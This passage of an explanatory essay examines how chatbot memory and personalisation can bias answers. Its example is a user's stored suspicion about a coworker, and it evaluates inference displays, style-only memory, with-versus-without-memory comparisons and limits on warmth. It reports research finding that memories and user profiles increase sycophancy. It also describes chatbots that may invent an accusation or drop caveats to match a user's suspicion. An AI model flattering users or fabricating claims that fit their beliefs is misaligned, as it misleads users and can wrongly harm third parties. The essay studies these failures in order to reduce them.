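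*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memories, which hold facts extracted from messages, from inferences, which go beyond what the user said. Its Reflective Layer shows users what a system inferred about them and which messages led to the inference. This could help users spot errors. For example, "you avoid conflict" is easier to challenge when users can see that it is based on a single quarrel.

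Bensal and colleagues provide the best evidence that fuller records improve accuracy. They found that prose summaries of both sides of a conversation led to much less sycophancy than extracted notes. The summaries preserved the assistant's objections, as the last row of the table would, but the researchers did not test separate fields for speaker, date and type.

The fields could also be wrong. A language model would have to fill them in, and memory software has already recorded hedged remarks about people as facts. Even correct fields would help only if the answering model used them.

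### Letting memory set only the style

A stricter design would let memory affect an answer's wording but not its facts. The chatbot would first answer without using memory. A second step would adjust the length, vocabulary and tone to the user's stored preferences, with an instruction to leave every claim unchanged. A third step could compare the two versions and reject the rewrite if it added or removed a claim.

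Letting a chatbot use only remembered style preferences would keep Tom's suspicion out of an answer about Roe, but it is hard to decide what counts as style. Even a preference for short answers, which seems harmless, can lead the chatbot to omit the statement that no record confirms an accusation. A preference for encouragement could lead it to omit criticism. Wang and colleagues found that user profiles (which included preferences) and retrieved memories worsened sycophantic bias by an average of 61.7%, so a design that let every "preference" through could bring the bias back.

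No published test appears to have compared the factual accuracy of such a system with that of ordinary memory. The system would also be unsuitable for many questions. If Tom asks how to apologise to Roe, the chatbot needs information about what happened between them.

### The same question with and without memory

Users can see what memory changed by comparing answers to the same question with and without it. Some Gemini users can select "Try without personalization" to regenerate a personalised answer. ChatGPT and Claude users can repeat the question in a new chat with memory off.

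*ConMem* (2026) automates the comparison. It produces one answer with a particular memory and one without it, then uses a language model to check whether the memory changed the answer. It classifies a change as useful, unnecessary or risky, and calls the effect neutral if nothing material changed. A useful change must be relevant, supported by the earlier conversation and no broader than that conversation justifies. Risky changes include unsupported and misattributed claims. The check would catch a chatbot that turned Tom's suspicion into a dismissal. It might miss one that reported his suspicion correctly, because the conversation does show that he had it.

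Suppose Tom asks whether an employer has ever fired Roe for theft. The table shows what he could learn from four possible pairs of answers.

| With memory | Without memory | What the pair suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| There have been concerns about Roe and missing money | No reliable information | The concerns probably came from Tom's notes | Whether Roe took the money |
| An employer dismissed Roe | No reliable information | Memory may have changed the answer or the web search | Whether the dismissal happened |
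| An employer dismissed Roe | An employer dismissed Roe | The claim does not depend on memory | Whether both answers describe another Daniel Roe |
| No reliable information | No reliable information | Memory had no visible effect | Whether a record exists that neither search found |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. ChatGPT can use remembered details to word a web search, so the version with memory might have added the name of Roe's employer and found a real report. Or it might have invented the dismissal because a dismissal fitted the stored suspicion. Tom would need to open the report to find out.

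The two answers could also differ by chance, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the accusation appears in 30% of answers whether or not memory is on. A single pair of answers would differ on this 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though memory had no effect. Repeating each version 20 times would be much more informative. If the accusation appeared in 12 of the 20 answers with memory and one of the 20 without, chance would be a poor explanation. Wang and colleagues drew 20 samples of each personalised answer when they tested whether personalisation left out useful options.

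Finding the responsible entry takes more work. With ten memories, removing one at a time takes only eleven answers, but it can miss duplicates. If two notes record the suspicion, removing either one doesn't change the answer because the other remains. Testing every combination would take 1,024 answers, not counting repeats.

This comparison measures the influence of memory, but only outside evidence can show which answer is true. Users might still use the comparison to decide which answer to believe. Tom already suspects that his chatbot is discreetly withholding something, so he could assume the fuller answer is better informed and feel surer that Roe is a thief.

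### Lost usefulness, more warnings and the appeal of warmth

Restricting memory has drawbacks. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed valued memory because they didn't have to repeat the background to a long assignment. Remembered opinions can also correct a model when the user is right, and a rule that kept all opinions out of memory would prevent this.

However, personalised answers are not always more useful. In tests by Wang and colleagues, personalisation worsened preference narrowing, a measure of the useful options an answer leaves out, by an average of 41.7%. A chatbot that assumes it knows what users want can leave out options they would have liked to consider.

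The second objection is that people would ignore yet another warning. Participants interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted to approve new memories, limit their uses and control what the system inferred, but they might not use such controls every day. In the data behind Attribution Shield, GPT-4o found enough personal data to rewrite at least 12,784 of 22,971 messages, or 56%, which suggests how often a careless warning system might interrupt. These messages came from conversations in which ChatGPT had saved something, so the share in ordinary use may be lower, but users would soon learn to dismiss a warning on every second message. Limiting warnings to unproved accusations about named people would make them rarer and perhaps more noticeable.

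Warmth is hard to restrict because many users want it. TechRadar's *This underrated ChatGPT feature lets you replace AI's annoying personality* recounts the backlash when GPT-5 replaced the friendlier GPT-4o. Many people who had used GPT-4o for emotional support missed its manner, and OpenAI restored it for paying users. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reports that OpenAI added the warmth setting in December 2025. The setting lets cautious users reduce the warmth, but a company that fears losing customers has little reason to discourage others from increasing it.

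One compromise is to reserve warmth for emotional support, as the more honest models in Shi and colleagues' experiment did. This rule would be hard to apply when one message calls for both comfort and facts. For example, Tom might write that he is miserable at work, can't bear another shift with Roe, and wants to know whether Roe has stolen before.
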